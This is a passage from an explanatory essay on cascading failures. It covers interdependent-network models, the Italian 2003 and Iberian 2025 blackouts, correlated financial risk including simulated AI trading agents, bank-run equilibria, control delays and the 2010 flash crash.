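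In the simpler lattice model, a partner's failure is fatal at any distance within the range, but heat weakens as it spreads, so each distant segment receives only a little. In simulations of two layers being warmed, long-range heat flow could therefore help the grids stay superconducting. The spread of damage also depended on direction, because a failed segment diverts current to the segments beside it. These results are predictions for future experiments, and they suggest that a map of dependencies needs to include the strength of each one.

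The experiments show that the mechanism works in real materials. They provide much less evidence about infrastructure, because the physicists designed their samples to have the required kind of dependence and did not test whether power grids have it.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

The best-known illustration of the model is the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. In the usual account, power stations shut down and disabled parts of the internet, and the loss of communication then shut down more power stations. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review by Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues including Buldyrev and Havlin, still cites the blackout as a case where failing communication and transport networks accelerated the failure of the grid.

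The official investigation describes a different sequence. UCTE, the association of European grid operators, published it as *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004):

- **03:01:** A Swiss line that helped to supply Italy shut down after electricity jumped from it to a tree. A second Swiss line took over much of its load and became overloaded. It could safely carry that load for only about 15 minutes, which the operators did not know.
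- **03:11:** The Swiss control centre telephoned its Italian counterpart and asked it to reduce imports by 300 megawatts. Italy did so within ten minutes, but the reduction was too small.
- **03:25:** The second line also shut down after contact with a tree, probably because it had overheated and sagged. About 12 seconds later, the remaining lines had disconnected and Italy was on its own.
- **Two and a half minutes after that:** The Italian grid collapsed. It had lost its imports, and power plants kept shutting down for reasons such as low frequency, turbine faults and hot exhaust gases.

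The committee's main reasons include the overload, the slow and inadequate response and the instability of the grid, but no failure of the internet or of communication equipment. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, acknowledge reports that communication failures hindered efforts to restore power. Such failures would have prolonged the blackout, but in the model they must make it spread. The timeline supports their reading, since the decisive failures took seconds or minutes and have electrical explanations.

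The blackout was a cascade of overloads and is a poor example of collapse through mutual dependence. A closer link between control centres might even have helped. The appropriate response to losing the first line was to switch off pumps at Italian storage plants, which were using about 3,500 megawatts. The Swiss operators could have asked for this by telephone.

### When communication protects the grid

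Korkali and colleagues object to the model of Buldyrev and colleagues as well as to its best-known example. Because electricity follows the laws of power flow, a line can overload even when the grid is fully connected. A region that loses its connection to the rest of the grid may also keep working if it has enough generators, whereas in the model every node outside the largest cluster fails.

Real grids also have defences against the dependence that the model assumes. Operators usually control the grids through dedicated communication networks, which do not use the public internet and mostly have backup batteries. If a communication node fails, the power equipment there usually keeps running, although operators can no longer monitor or control it.

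To see how much this matters, Korkali and colleagues simulated a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They coupled it to a communication network with almost the same layout and made 5% of the nodes fail at random. Once per simulated minute, a control centre used the data it could still receive to work out which customers and generators to cut back in order to relieve overloaded lines. They compared three versions of this system with the model of Buldyrev and colleagues:

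| Model | Effect of coupling more nodes |
|---|---|
| Buldyrev and colleagues' model | Makes collapse more likely |
| Communication never fails | Makes collapse less likely |
| Communication may fail where customers lose power | Makes collapse less likely |
| As above, but a communication failure also shuts down the power node | Makes collapse more likely |

Coupling helps in two of the versions because the control centre can stop overloads from spreading. It does harm when losing communication immediately disables power equipment, an assumption Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic. They therefore disagree with Buldyrev and colleagues largely about what a node can still do after its partner fails.

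The simpler model is still of some use for power grids. Korkali and colleagues found that different layouts ranked in much the same order in simple network models as in their power-flow model, with lattices among the least robust and networks with large hubs the most robust. Hubs remained an advantage even when the researchers coupled the networks. This is consistent with the work of Buldyrev and colleagues, who had identified a weakness in hubs whose partners have few links. When the second network is a near-copy of the grid, a hub's partner is usually another hub.

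The favourable results also depend on a control centre that calculates a good response every minute. A communication network protects a grid only if operators or automatic systems use it well. In Italy, operators had 24 minutes between the loss of the first line and the second, and the telephone worked, but they still did too little.

Valdez and colleagues reply to such criticism in general terms. They accept that their models are simplified, and say that the purpose is to demonstrate possible mechanisms, not to predict how a particular system will behave, which is the job of an engineering model. They argue that adding every technical detail would make it hard to understand why a system behaves as it does. This is a reasonable defence of the models as physics, but it does not justify applying the 39% threshold, or the claim that any dependence between lattices is dangerous, to an actual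 grid.

In *The "weak" interdependence of infrastructure systems produces mixed percolation transitions*, Liu, Eisenberg and colleagues (2018) keep the network approach but relax the assumption that a node always fails when its partner does. They point out that real infrastructure has emergency procedures that can contain a failure. In their model, a tolerance parameter sets how likely a node is to survive its partner's failure.

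### Links that carry load from one grid to another

Links between networks can also help them directly by spreading load over more components, much as loans can spread losses over more banks. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied links that carry load, such as power lines between two grids. They call these networks interdependent, but no node needs a partner in the other network to work.

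They used a sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load and land on randomly chosen nodes. When a node holds more than its capacity, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A few grains disappear along the way, so the load does not build up forever.

Brummitt and colleagues simulated two random networks and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. When this share rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, a cascade covering more than half of a given network became 70% less likely, because the neighbouring network absorbed some of the load. Beyond a certain point, more links made large cascades more likely again, because they gave the neighbour more ways to pass on its own load. The added links also raised the capacity of the nodes they joined, so the system could hold more load, which fed larger cascades.

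The best number of links between two networks depends on which cascades one wants to prevent. Isolation minimises small cascades within a network but makes its largest ones more likely. Links that protect one network from its largest cascades can also make the largest cascades across both networks bigger. A grid operator that looked only at its own network would miss this effect.

The model leaves out the laws of power flow, so its 7.5% is not a target for engineers. Brummitt and colleagues tested their method on the layouts of two connected grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them, and their approximate calculations agreed well with the simulations. By contrast, when Korkali and colleagues simulated communication links, the best choice was always to couple either every node or none.

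Two grid owners may also disagree about how many links to build between their grids. Brummitt and colleagues found that if the grids differ in capacity or in how often cascades start, only one owner can have the number of links that suits it best. The grid with more capacity also causes larger cascades in the other, which gives each owner a reason to keep adding capacity.

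## Why many components change state together and do not return

When two interdependent networks collapse, thousands of nodes fail together. This is a correlated transition. Cascades can cause such transitions, but so can other processes.

Suppose a system has 1,000 components, and each fails in a given year with probability 1%. On average 10 fail per year, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation affects how far a single year can depart from that average. If N components each fail with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the failed share is

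√( p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N] )

If failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 2.2 points, seven times as large. A correlation of 0.05 is almost impossible to notice in a single pair of components, where it raises the chance that both fail in the same year from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

Adding components shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/N part of the formula. With a million components, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 points if they are independent, but stays at 2.2 if ρ is 0.05. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the part that remains a risk floor, because diversification cannot remove it.

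### Three sources of correlation

Failures can be correlated because they spread from one component to others, or because a common cause, such as a storm, hits all the components. Components that share a design, a program or a set of instructions can also fail together because they respond in the same way to the same conditions.

Components often change state together because they share both a cause and a rule for responding to it. If share prices drop by 10%, every investor sees the same drop. Whether they all sell at once depends on whether they have chosen the same trigger for selling.

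Each source can produce much the same numbers in a system of 1,000 components:

- **Common cause:** In one year out of 20, a storm raises each component's probability of failure from 0.5% to 10.5%. The average is still 10 failures a year, and the standard deviation is 2.2 points.
- **Spread:** On average 1.4 components a year fail on their own, and each failure directly causes 0.86 more. The average is again 10, and the standard deviation is about 2.3 points.
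- **Same rule:** All the components run the same program. In one year out of 20, they meet an input that it handles badly, and about a tenth of them crash. The arithmetic is the same as for the storm.

An analyst who had only the yearly totals could measure the correlation but would struggle to identify its source.

### Telling the sources apart

The order of events helps distinguish spread from a shared cause, because spread takes time and needs some link between the components. The order is rarely enough on its own, since a storm that crosses a country also hits one place after another.

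Experiments give the best evidence. Physicists saw a sudden jump when they coupled two superconducting grids, but not when they tested each grid separately. To test for a shared rule, researchers could give half the components a different rule and expose all of them to the same shock.

Researchers cannot run such experiments on a stock market, so they use statistics to remove the effect of a suspected common cause. *Partial correlation analysis* (Kenett, Huang and colleagues, 2014) applies one such method to financial markets. A partial correlation is the correlation left between two quantities after removing the part a third can account for. Suppose two stocks have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the market index. Their partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.7²), or 0.02, so the index accounts for almost all of the link between them.

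But the index is an average of stocks. If traders copy one another, their copying moves the index, and removing the index also removes the evidence of copying. *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* (2009) notes the same ambiguity in the pattern of nearly all stocks rising and falling together. The pattern could come from a strong outside factor affecting them all, or from a collective response by the market.

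The Arab Spring shows how hard it is to tell contagion from common cause in real data. Protests began in Tunisia in December 2010 and broke out in 16 more countries within three months. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2018), in *Coupled catastrophes*, looked for signs of both. Protests tended to start about three days earlier for each additional percentage point of unemployment, though the relation was weak (p = 0.06). Food prices did not predict the starting dates. Of the 20 countries with protests, 11 bordered a country where protests had started earlier, which is more than random dates would usually produce (p = 0.02).

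The border result favours contagion, but neighbouring countries also tend to have similar economies and governments, so a common cause could produce the same map. The result on food prices does not rule them out as a cause either, because a price rise that affected every country equally would not show up in the differences between their starting dates.

### Stocks that fall together

Stock prices provide much longer records. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, examines 20 large US stocks between 1990 and 2022. The average correlation between two of the stocks was 0.18 in the calmer half of the days and 0.48 in the most volatile tenth.

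From 1939 to 2010, the average correlation among the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index rose roughly linearly with the size of the index's move. The correlation was about 0.27 in periods when the index barely fell, about 0.52 when it fell by three standard deviations, and 0.38 when it rose by three standard deviations. *Persistent collective trend in stock markets* (2010) also found stronger correlations in falling markets than in rising ones, and the difference held for most pairs of stocks.

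A risk model with fixed correlations therefore underestimates risk in a crisis, when investors most need it. Suppose an investor divides money equally among 20 stocks that are all equally volatile. The formula used for the 1,000 components gives a portfolio 47% as volatile as a single stock at the calm-market correlation of 0.18, and 71% as volatile at the crisis correlation of 0.48. A model that kept the calm-market correlation would underestimate the portfolio's volatility in a crisis by a third. If each stock also became twice as volatile, the portfolio would become three times as volatile as it was in the calm market.

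Helbing criticizes copulas, formulas that combine the separate probabilities of many risks into a joint probability. Banks need something like them to price a bundle of loans. Helbing considers copulas reasonable if correlations stay constant, but points out that correlations depend strongly on the state of the financial system.

Stocks can become more correlated even if falling stocks don't drag others down. Suppose each stock's return is the sum of market-wide news and news about that company. If the market-wide news becomes twice as large and the company news stays the same, the correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.47. That rise is almost as large as the one in Kohli's data, and it requires no change in how stocks affect one another. But it cannot explain why falls and rises differ, so there must also be another cause.

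Correlations do not rise in every market. *The source of financial contagion and spillovers* tracks how closely other stock markets moved with the US market. The correlations for the British, Italian, Spanish and Turkish indices began to rise in 2008 and reached record levels during the European debt crisis, but the correlation for China's index did not follow this pattern.

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, may also make prices move together. *High-Frequency Trading Synchronizes Prices in Financial Markets* (2012) compares 120 US stocks over 30-second intervals. The more of a stock's trading came from high-frequency traders, the more closely its price followed the average of the others. Similar trading programs could explain this, but the comparison cannot rule out that high-frequency traders prefer stocks that already follow the market.

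### When investors follow the same rules

A shared rule may have contributed to the crash of October 1987. Kohli notes that investors then had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to limit each investor's losses by selling shares as prices fell. The shared rule made the investors sell together, and their sales pushed prices down further, which spread the losses and triggered more sales.

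Kohli mainly examines a possible repeat involving AI agents that manage people's savings. No data yet exist on how such agents trade on a large scale, so the work uses a simulation. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not AI language models.

The simulated market has 20 stocks, whose underlying returns Kohli drew from the 1990–2022 data. Each agent predicts which stocks will do well, partly from signals it shares with other agents. It adjusts its client's holdings and checks their risk every day. Half the agents sell when recent volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve their clients' holdings after a loss of more than 15% from the peak. Large net sales push prices down, which can trigger more sales.

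Kohli finds that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents themselves cause the whole market to fall by more than 0.6% when they manage 1% of the market, 1.4% when they manage 5% and 2.2% when they manage 15%. These thresholds are 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with automated advisers that hold the same views but review each client only once a month, on staggered dates.

Several changes to the agents reduced this fall, measured with agents managing 5% of the market:

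| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size | None measurable |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' total trading on busy days | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's selling rules | 52% smaller |
| Spread trades, cap and different settings together | 63% smaller |

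Surprisingly, having more AI providers did not help. In the base case, one provider serves 80% of the agents, and their views vary about as much as those of two independent investors would. But agents acting on their views about stocks mostly move money from one stock to another. The whole market falls when the selling rules make agents cut all their holdings at once, and those rules are the same whichever provider an agent uses.

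Giving agents different settings worked best against the rule based on volatility, probably because every agent sees the same volatility at the same time. Slower trading worked best against the rule based on losses, where different settings probably help less because clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) seems to disagree because it recommends using different AI models, but it considers a different danger, in which an attacker manipulates a model or data feed that many trading agents share. Kohli's simulations support using different models in that case. When false information reached only one provider's agents, the market fell by up to 1.05% if the provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached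 every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference.

Acting alike can also be useful, but a system whose components share a rule depends heavily on whether that rule is right. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and found that the more capable models were more alike in how their trades deviated from what the gap between price and true value justified. In a simulated market with accurate information, adding AI traders still brought the price closer to the true value. When all the AI traders read the same false commentary, claiming that the shares were worth 25–30% less than they were, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as it was without AI traders.

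Kohli's model leaves out investors who might notice the agents' selling and either buy the shares cheaply, which could soften the fall, or sell ahead of the agents and make it worse. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The more general result, that a rule protecting one investor can harm a market in which many investors use it, is easier to trust because it has a precedent in 1987.

### Two stable states

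Components that change together may also fail to change back. Brummitt and colleagues use one of the simplest equations with this property:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + a

Here x is the state of a system, such as the number of people protesting in a country, and a is a condition that changes slowly, such as economic hardship. When a is between −0.385 and 0.385, the system has two stable equilibria, one low and one high, with an unstable equilibrium between them. The system moves toward the low equilibrium if x is below the unstable one, and toward the high equilibrium if x is above it.

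Suppose a rises slowly from −0.4 to 0.4 and then falls back:

| Condition a | State while a rises | State while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.30 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

At the tipping point, a = 0.385, the low equilibrium disappears and the system jumps to the high one. If a then returns to 0.3, the system stays high, because a high equilibrium exists there too. It drops back only when a falls below −0.385. A system has hysteresis when undoing a change does not undo its effect. The coupled superconducting grids also have hysteresis, which is why their resistance jumped and dropped at different temperatures.

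Hysteresis makes a jump much harder to reverse than to prevent. Lowering *a* by 0.01 just before the jump would have prevented it, but reversing it just afterward requires lowering *a* by almost 0.8.

Coupling strength can itself have a tipping point. In *Systemic risk in multiplex networks with asymmetric coupling and threshold feedback*, Burkholz, Leduc and colleagues (2015) modelled firms that each have a core business and a subsidiary. If the core business fails, so does the subsidiary. If only the subsidiary fails, the core business becomes more vulnerable, and the stronger the coupling, the greater this effect. Without this coupling, fewer than 0.5% of the core businesses would fail. In some simulations, a small increase in coupling was enough to go from almost no core businesses failing to nearly all of them failing. In others, where the subsidiaries were robust enough, no large cascade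 occurred.

### How one shift tips other systems

Brummitt and colleagues then let one system, X, influence another, Y:

dy/dt = −y³ + y + b + σx

The condition b plays the same role for Y as a does for X, and σ is the strength of the coupling. With σ = 0.2, a low X holds Y back, and Y does not tip until b reaches 0.50. When X tips, x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15, and Y's tipping point drops to 0.15. If b is between 0.15 and 0.50, Y tips together with X. Doubling σ doubles the width of this range, so stronger coupling makes joint shifts more likely.

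A shift can also skip a system. Suppose Y influences a third system, Z, with the same strength, and b is 0, so Y is far from tipping. When X tips, Y moves only from −1.05 to −0.85, but this lowers Z's tipping point from 0.596 to 0.556. If Z's condition is 0.57, Z tips even though Y, the only link between X and Z, does not.

Many models of cascades cannot produce such a hop because their components are either working or failed, and a working component has no effect on the others. Real components can often affect others without failing themselves. A large bank that survives a shock may still lend less, and a small bank that was already struggling may then fail. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this may have happened after 2008, when hundreds of small US banks failed but few large ones did. The small banks' own bad loans are another possible explanation.

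In the Arab Spring data, Brummitt and colleagues looked for hops along the strongest Facebook connections between countries. They found ten, including one from Egypt to Bahrain through Saudi Arabia, where protests began last of the three. Shuffling the dates at random produced fewer hops in 93% of cases, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The Facebook data also date from 2012, after most of the protests had begun. The mathematical result is better supported than this example. It shows that failures can spread without an unbroken chain, so finding a healthy component between two failed ones does not show that the failures had separate causes.

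### Early warning signals

Small disturbances fade more slowly near a tipping point of this kind, as they do when the two coupled components are near their threshold. In the equation for X, a small disturbance halves in 0.35 units of time at a = 0, 0.81 at a = 0.3 and 3.7 at a = 0.38. If small random shocks keep hitting the system, their effects accumulate, and the variance of x is about ten times as large at a = 0.38 as at a = 0. An observer could in principle notice these changes without knowing the equation.

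Rising correlation may be a warning too. *Correlations, Risk and Crisis* (2009) describes it in groups under stress, including people in polar regions, trees in polluted air, poisoned rats and banks in a financial crisis. The paper also describes systems in which correlation falls under stress.

These signals can fail when a large shock tips a system that is not yet close to its tipping point. At *a* = 0.3, for example, a sudden push of 0.45 is enough, though recovery has slowed only moderately. They can also fail when *a* rises quickly, because the system may tip before anyone has enough data to measure a trend.

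False alarms are also possible, because variance rises when the shocks get bigger, and slow recovery can precede a gradual and reversible change.

Some systems, such as the two power lines that fed a town, give no such signal because nothing happens below the threshold. Helbing expects more warning where components differ, since the weakest fail first. This holds for the fibre bundle, where many fibres break before the bundle does if their strengths vary widely. If all the fibres were equally strong, none would break until all did.

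Finally, people may monitor the wrong quantity. In Kohli's simulation, yearly market volatility is 19.5% without AI agents and 19.7% when they manage 15% of the market, so a regulator who monitored volatility would miss the added risk of sudden falls. A better measure was an index based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. It accounted for about 56% of the differences in later falls between simulated economies, while the concentration of AI providers accounted for none. This result comes only from the simulation, and the index would need to be recalibrated on real trading data.

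### Whether equilibrium models can describe cascades

Helbing argues that two standard approaches in economics are "fundamentally incompatible with probabilistic cascade effects". Equilibrium models, in his account, treat an economy as settling into balance unless an outside shock disturbs it. Representative-agent models replace many different firms or people with one average decision-maker.

The criticism of representative agents is largely right. A load of 0.26 per fibre breaks every fibre in the fibre bundle because the fibres differ in strength. A model with one average fibre, whose strength is 0.5, would predict that the bundle easily holds that load.

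Helbing's criticism of equilibrium models is too broad. A well-known counterexample is the model of bank runs in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), published thirty years before his article. A bank lends for long periods but lets depositors withdraw at any time. This helps people who do not know when they will need their money, but it also makes runs possible.

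Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example with 100 people who each deposit 1. The bank's investments are worth 2 per unit if it waits until the second date, but only 1 if it sells them on the first. It promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws on the first date and divides what is left among those who wait. Twenty-five people need their money early. The other 75 can wait, and each has to guess how many will withdraw:

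| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each who waits |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.81 |
| 50% | 1.44 |
| 56.25% | 1.28 |
| 60% | 1.16 |
| 70% | 0.69 |
| 79% or more | 0 |

If depositors expect only 25% to withdraw, waiting pays more than 1.28, so the 75 wait. If they expect everyone to withdraw, waiting pays nothing, so everyone withdraws. Each expectation comes true, and both outcomes are equilibria because no depositor could do better by changing their own choice alone. The tipping point between them is an expected withdrawal rate of 56.25%.

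The bank can therefore collapse even though its investments are sound. All three sources of correlation contribute. A newspaper story may alarm everyone at once, depositors reason in the same way, and each withdrawal leaves less for the others. The damage also outlasts the panic. Once the bank has sold its investments for 1, it cannot recover their value of 2 even if confidence returns. Depositors who can wait do so as long as they expect fewer than 56.25% to withdraw, so withdrawals would stay at 25% up to the tipping point and give no early warning.

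Diamond and Dybvig's model also supports the point about representative agents. A single depositor who owned all 100 deposits would have no other depositors to get ahead of, and so would withdraw only what was needed.

Equilibrium models can thus include tipping points and sudden collapse without an outside shock to the bank's investments, but they are weaker at explaining what triggers the collapse. *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes on bank runs, points out that Diamond and Dybvig offer no theory of which equilibrium will occur. In principle, even sunspots could start a run if everyone believed that they did. According to Money and Banking's *Bank runs and panics*, however, real runs start when something casts doubt on a bank's assets. US runs between 1863 and 1913 typically came at the peak of the business cycle, when depositors could expect more borrowers to default.

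The bank-run model also assumes that all depositors choose at the same moment, before they know what the others have done, so it cannot show how one withdrawal leads to the next or how long a run takes. Helbing is right that, to study either, economists need models that follow a cascade step by step.

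## When a cascade is faster than people can react

People can stop a cascade only if their corrections take effect before it grows too large to control. That depends on how fast the cascade grows and how long a correction takes. Helbing's statement that changes may be too fast for people includes no figure for either, but a standard result in control theory relates the two.

### The longest delay that still works

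Let x be how far a system has moved from its equilibrium, and suppose that x grows at rate a if nobody acts. An operator watches x and applies a correction in proportion to it, but the correction takes effect only after a delay τ. This delay includes the time needed to notice the problem, work out what it is, decide what to do and operate the equipment. If k is the strength of the correction, then

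dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

A correction weaker than the growth fails, so k must be above a. A correction that is too strong also fails. It still responds to the old deviation after the system has returned to equilibrium, and so pushes the system past it. At the upper limit, x swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking. Putting x = cos(ωt) into the equation, where ω is the frequency of the swing, gives two conditions:

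a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ)

Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ)

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is larger than the angle in radians, so the left-hand side is above 1. The equation therefore has a solution in this range only if aτ is below 1. In that case, any k between a and a/cos(ωτ) brings the system back to equilibrium. The two limits on k meet as aτ approaches 1, and once aτ reaches 1, every correction is too weak, too strong or both.

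An operator who needs 10 minutes can therefore hold only a deviation that grows by less than 0.1 per minute, which means that it takes more than 0.693/0.1 = 6.9 minutes to double. Even above that limit, the operator may have little room for error:

| Doubling time | aτ with a 10-minute delay | Values of k that work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.23 | 1 to 6.2 times a |
| 14 minutes | 0.50 | 1 to 2.6 times a |
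| 8 minutes | 0.87 | 1 to 1.2 times a |
| 6.9 minutes or less | 1 or more | None |

With a doubling time of 8 minutes, the operator's correction would have to match the growth rate to within about 20%, which is difficult in an emergency.

The condition applies to an operator who responds only to the last measured deviation. An operator with an accurate model of the system can do better by calculating how large the deviation will be when a new correction takes effect, and sizing the correction for that. The calculation uses the growth rate and the earlier corrections that have not yet taken effect. With a perfect model, this works for any delay the system survives.

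The model has to be very good, though. A deviation that doubles every 2 minutes grows 32-fold during a 10-minute delay before the first correction. An operator who believes the doubling time is 2.2 minutes will prepare for 23-fold growth, and the correction will leave a deviation almost nine times as large as the original. New disturbances during the delay also grow before anyone can respond. People's ability to handle a fast cascade therefore depends partly on what they learned about the system beforehand.

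### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds, in a blackout that affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's findings appear in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

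The 2025 Iberian cascade spread through voltage, not through overloads like those that brought down the Italian grid in 2003. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains the physics for non-specialists. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A power line does both, but it absorbs more when it carries more current, so lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

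Wind and solar power supplied about 70% of Spain's electricity that day, mostly from plants in the south-west. These plants ran at a "fixed power factor", so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. The grid operator relied on ten conventional power stations to adjust to changes in voltage, and few of them were in the south-west.

The main events, as ENTSO-E and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* report them, were:

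- **12:03 to 12:22:** Power and voltage oscillated twice, for about five minutes and then for about three. Operators reconnected lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but the voltage rose.
- **12:32:00:** Voltages began to rise quickly. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and so absorbed less reactive power. Smaller plants and rooftop solar panels also began to disconnect.
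- **12:32:57:** A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage and cut off 355 megawatts of generation.
- **12:33:16:** Another 727 megawatts went offline near Badajoz.
- **12:33:17 to 12:33:18:** Plants in five provinces, with a combined output of 928 megawatts, disconnected.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid, and frequency dropped.
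- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France disconnected.
- **12:33:24:** The last link to France, a direct-current line, stopped carrying power.

Each time a plant disconnected, the voltage rose for two reasons. The plant stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output carried less current, so they absorbed less too. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) quantifies the first effect. At a typical power factor of 0.98, the early 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption, and the loss of the Granada transformer removed another 165. The higher voltage then disconnected more plants.

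The generation lost in the large disconnections tripled between 12:32:57 and 12:33:16, equivalent to doubling every 12 seconds. If it had grown steadily at that rate, an operator who responded only to the current deviation would have needed a delay below 17 seconds to contain it. The total then almost doubled within two seconds, which would have cut that limit to about three seconds. The losses came in jumps, so these limits are only rough, but no control room can diagnose a new kind of failure and switch equipment by hand that quickly. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only generators and electronic devices that adjust automatically could have limited the voltage.

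### What the automatic defences did

Automatic equipment did act in those seconds, with mixed results. Overvoltage protection disconnects a plant to prevent damage to its equipment, but here each disconnection raised the voltage further for the plants still connected. Bialek notes that plants disconnected even though voltages on the Spanish transmission grid were below the permitted maximum of 435 kilovolts. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the transmission side was at 417.9 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Some plants had protection set below the required limits, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Protection also responded to voltages inside the plants and their local networks, which could differ from those on the transmission grid.

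Load shedding cuts off some customers when the frequency falls, so that the remaining generators can supply the rest. It worked as designed from 12:33:19, but its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, and here the voltage was already high. Load shedding raised it further, because it disconnected equipment that absorbs reactive power and reduced the load on the lines. The investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The lines to France disconnected in time to protect the rest of Europe.

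More inertia, the spinning mass of conventional generators that slows changes in frequency, would not have prevented the blackout either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more of it. This contradicts the popular explanation that renewable plants caused the blackout by providing too little inertia.

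Spain's neighbours had automatic controls that might have helped. In France, about half the shunt reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly, while operators in Spain had to connect theirs by hand. Portugal requires all but the smallest wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and it had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought its grid down. These grids differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that speed was an obstacle largely because Spain relied on people to do a task that had to be done quickly.

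### What operators could have done earlier

The oscillations ended at 12:22, and the voltage began rising rapidly at 12:32. Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at that point, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. They could have reconnected more in those ten minutes. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

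But operators had little reason to think they needed more, because the voltage was within its limits and the oscillations had stopped. pv magazine reports that operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied. Several conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and nobody was monitoring most of the rooftop solar panels that disconnected.

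There had also been earlier opportunities to act. Unusual voltage changes began at 10:30. The evening before, a power station in Andalusia had reported that it would be unavailable. Another replaced it overnight, but in the morning the grid operator decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. It later asked an additional plant to connect, but the plant was not ready before the blackout.

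Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blames generators more than its own controls. It argues that its reactors worked correctly but cannot make up for power stations that fail to adjust as the rules require. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this reading, but it is right that reactors switch on or off in fixed steps and cannot follow a voltage that changes from second to second. The reactors might still have created a safer starting point at 12:32, even if they could not have stopped the voltage rise at 12:33. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies. Bialek reported in August that the proceedings had not yet produced results.

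A better warning seems possible. Albustami and Taha developed a method that checks a set of possible next events, such as losing a plant or switching a reactor. It calculates whether each event would push the voltage at any plant's protection equipment above the equipment's setting before the controls could respond. They tested the method on four standard model grids and on a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian cascade. The method identified every event that led to a further disconnection within the time it covers, including the one that started the cascade.

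Such a method needs the settings of the protection equipment and good bounds on the voltages inside plants. Spanish operators lacked much of this information. The method can flag gaps in the data, but operators would still have had to fill them before 28 April.

### The flash crash of 2010

Markets are another test case, because computers now trade much faster than people can. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. It closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

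The official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, worked on it with the SEC, which regulates securities. Their final findings, published in September 2010, trace the crash to one investment firm's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to *Crash Cart*, by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), investors were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers.

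WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the firm used an algorithm that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same number of contracts, using methods that took price and time into account, had taken the firm more than five hours.

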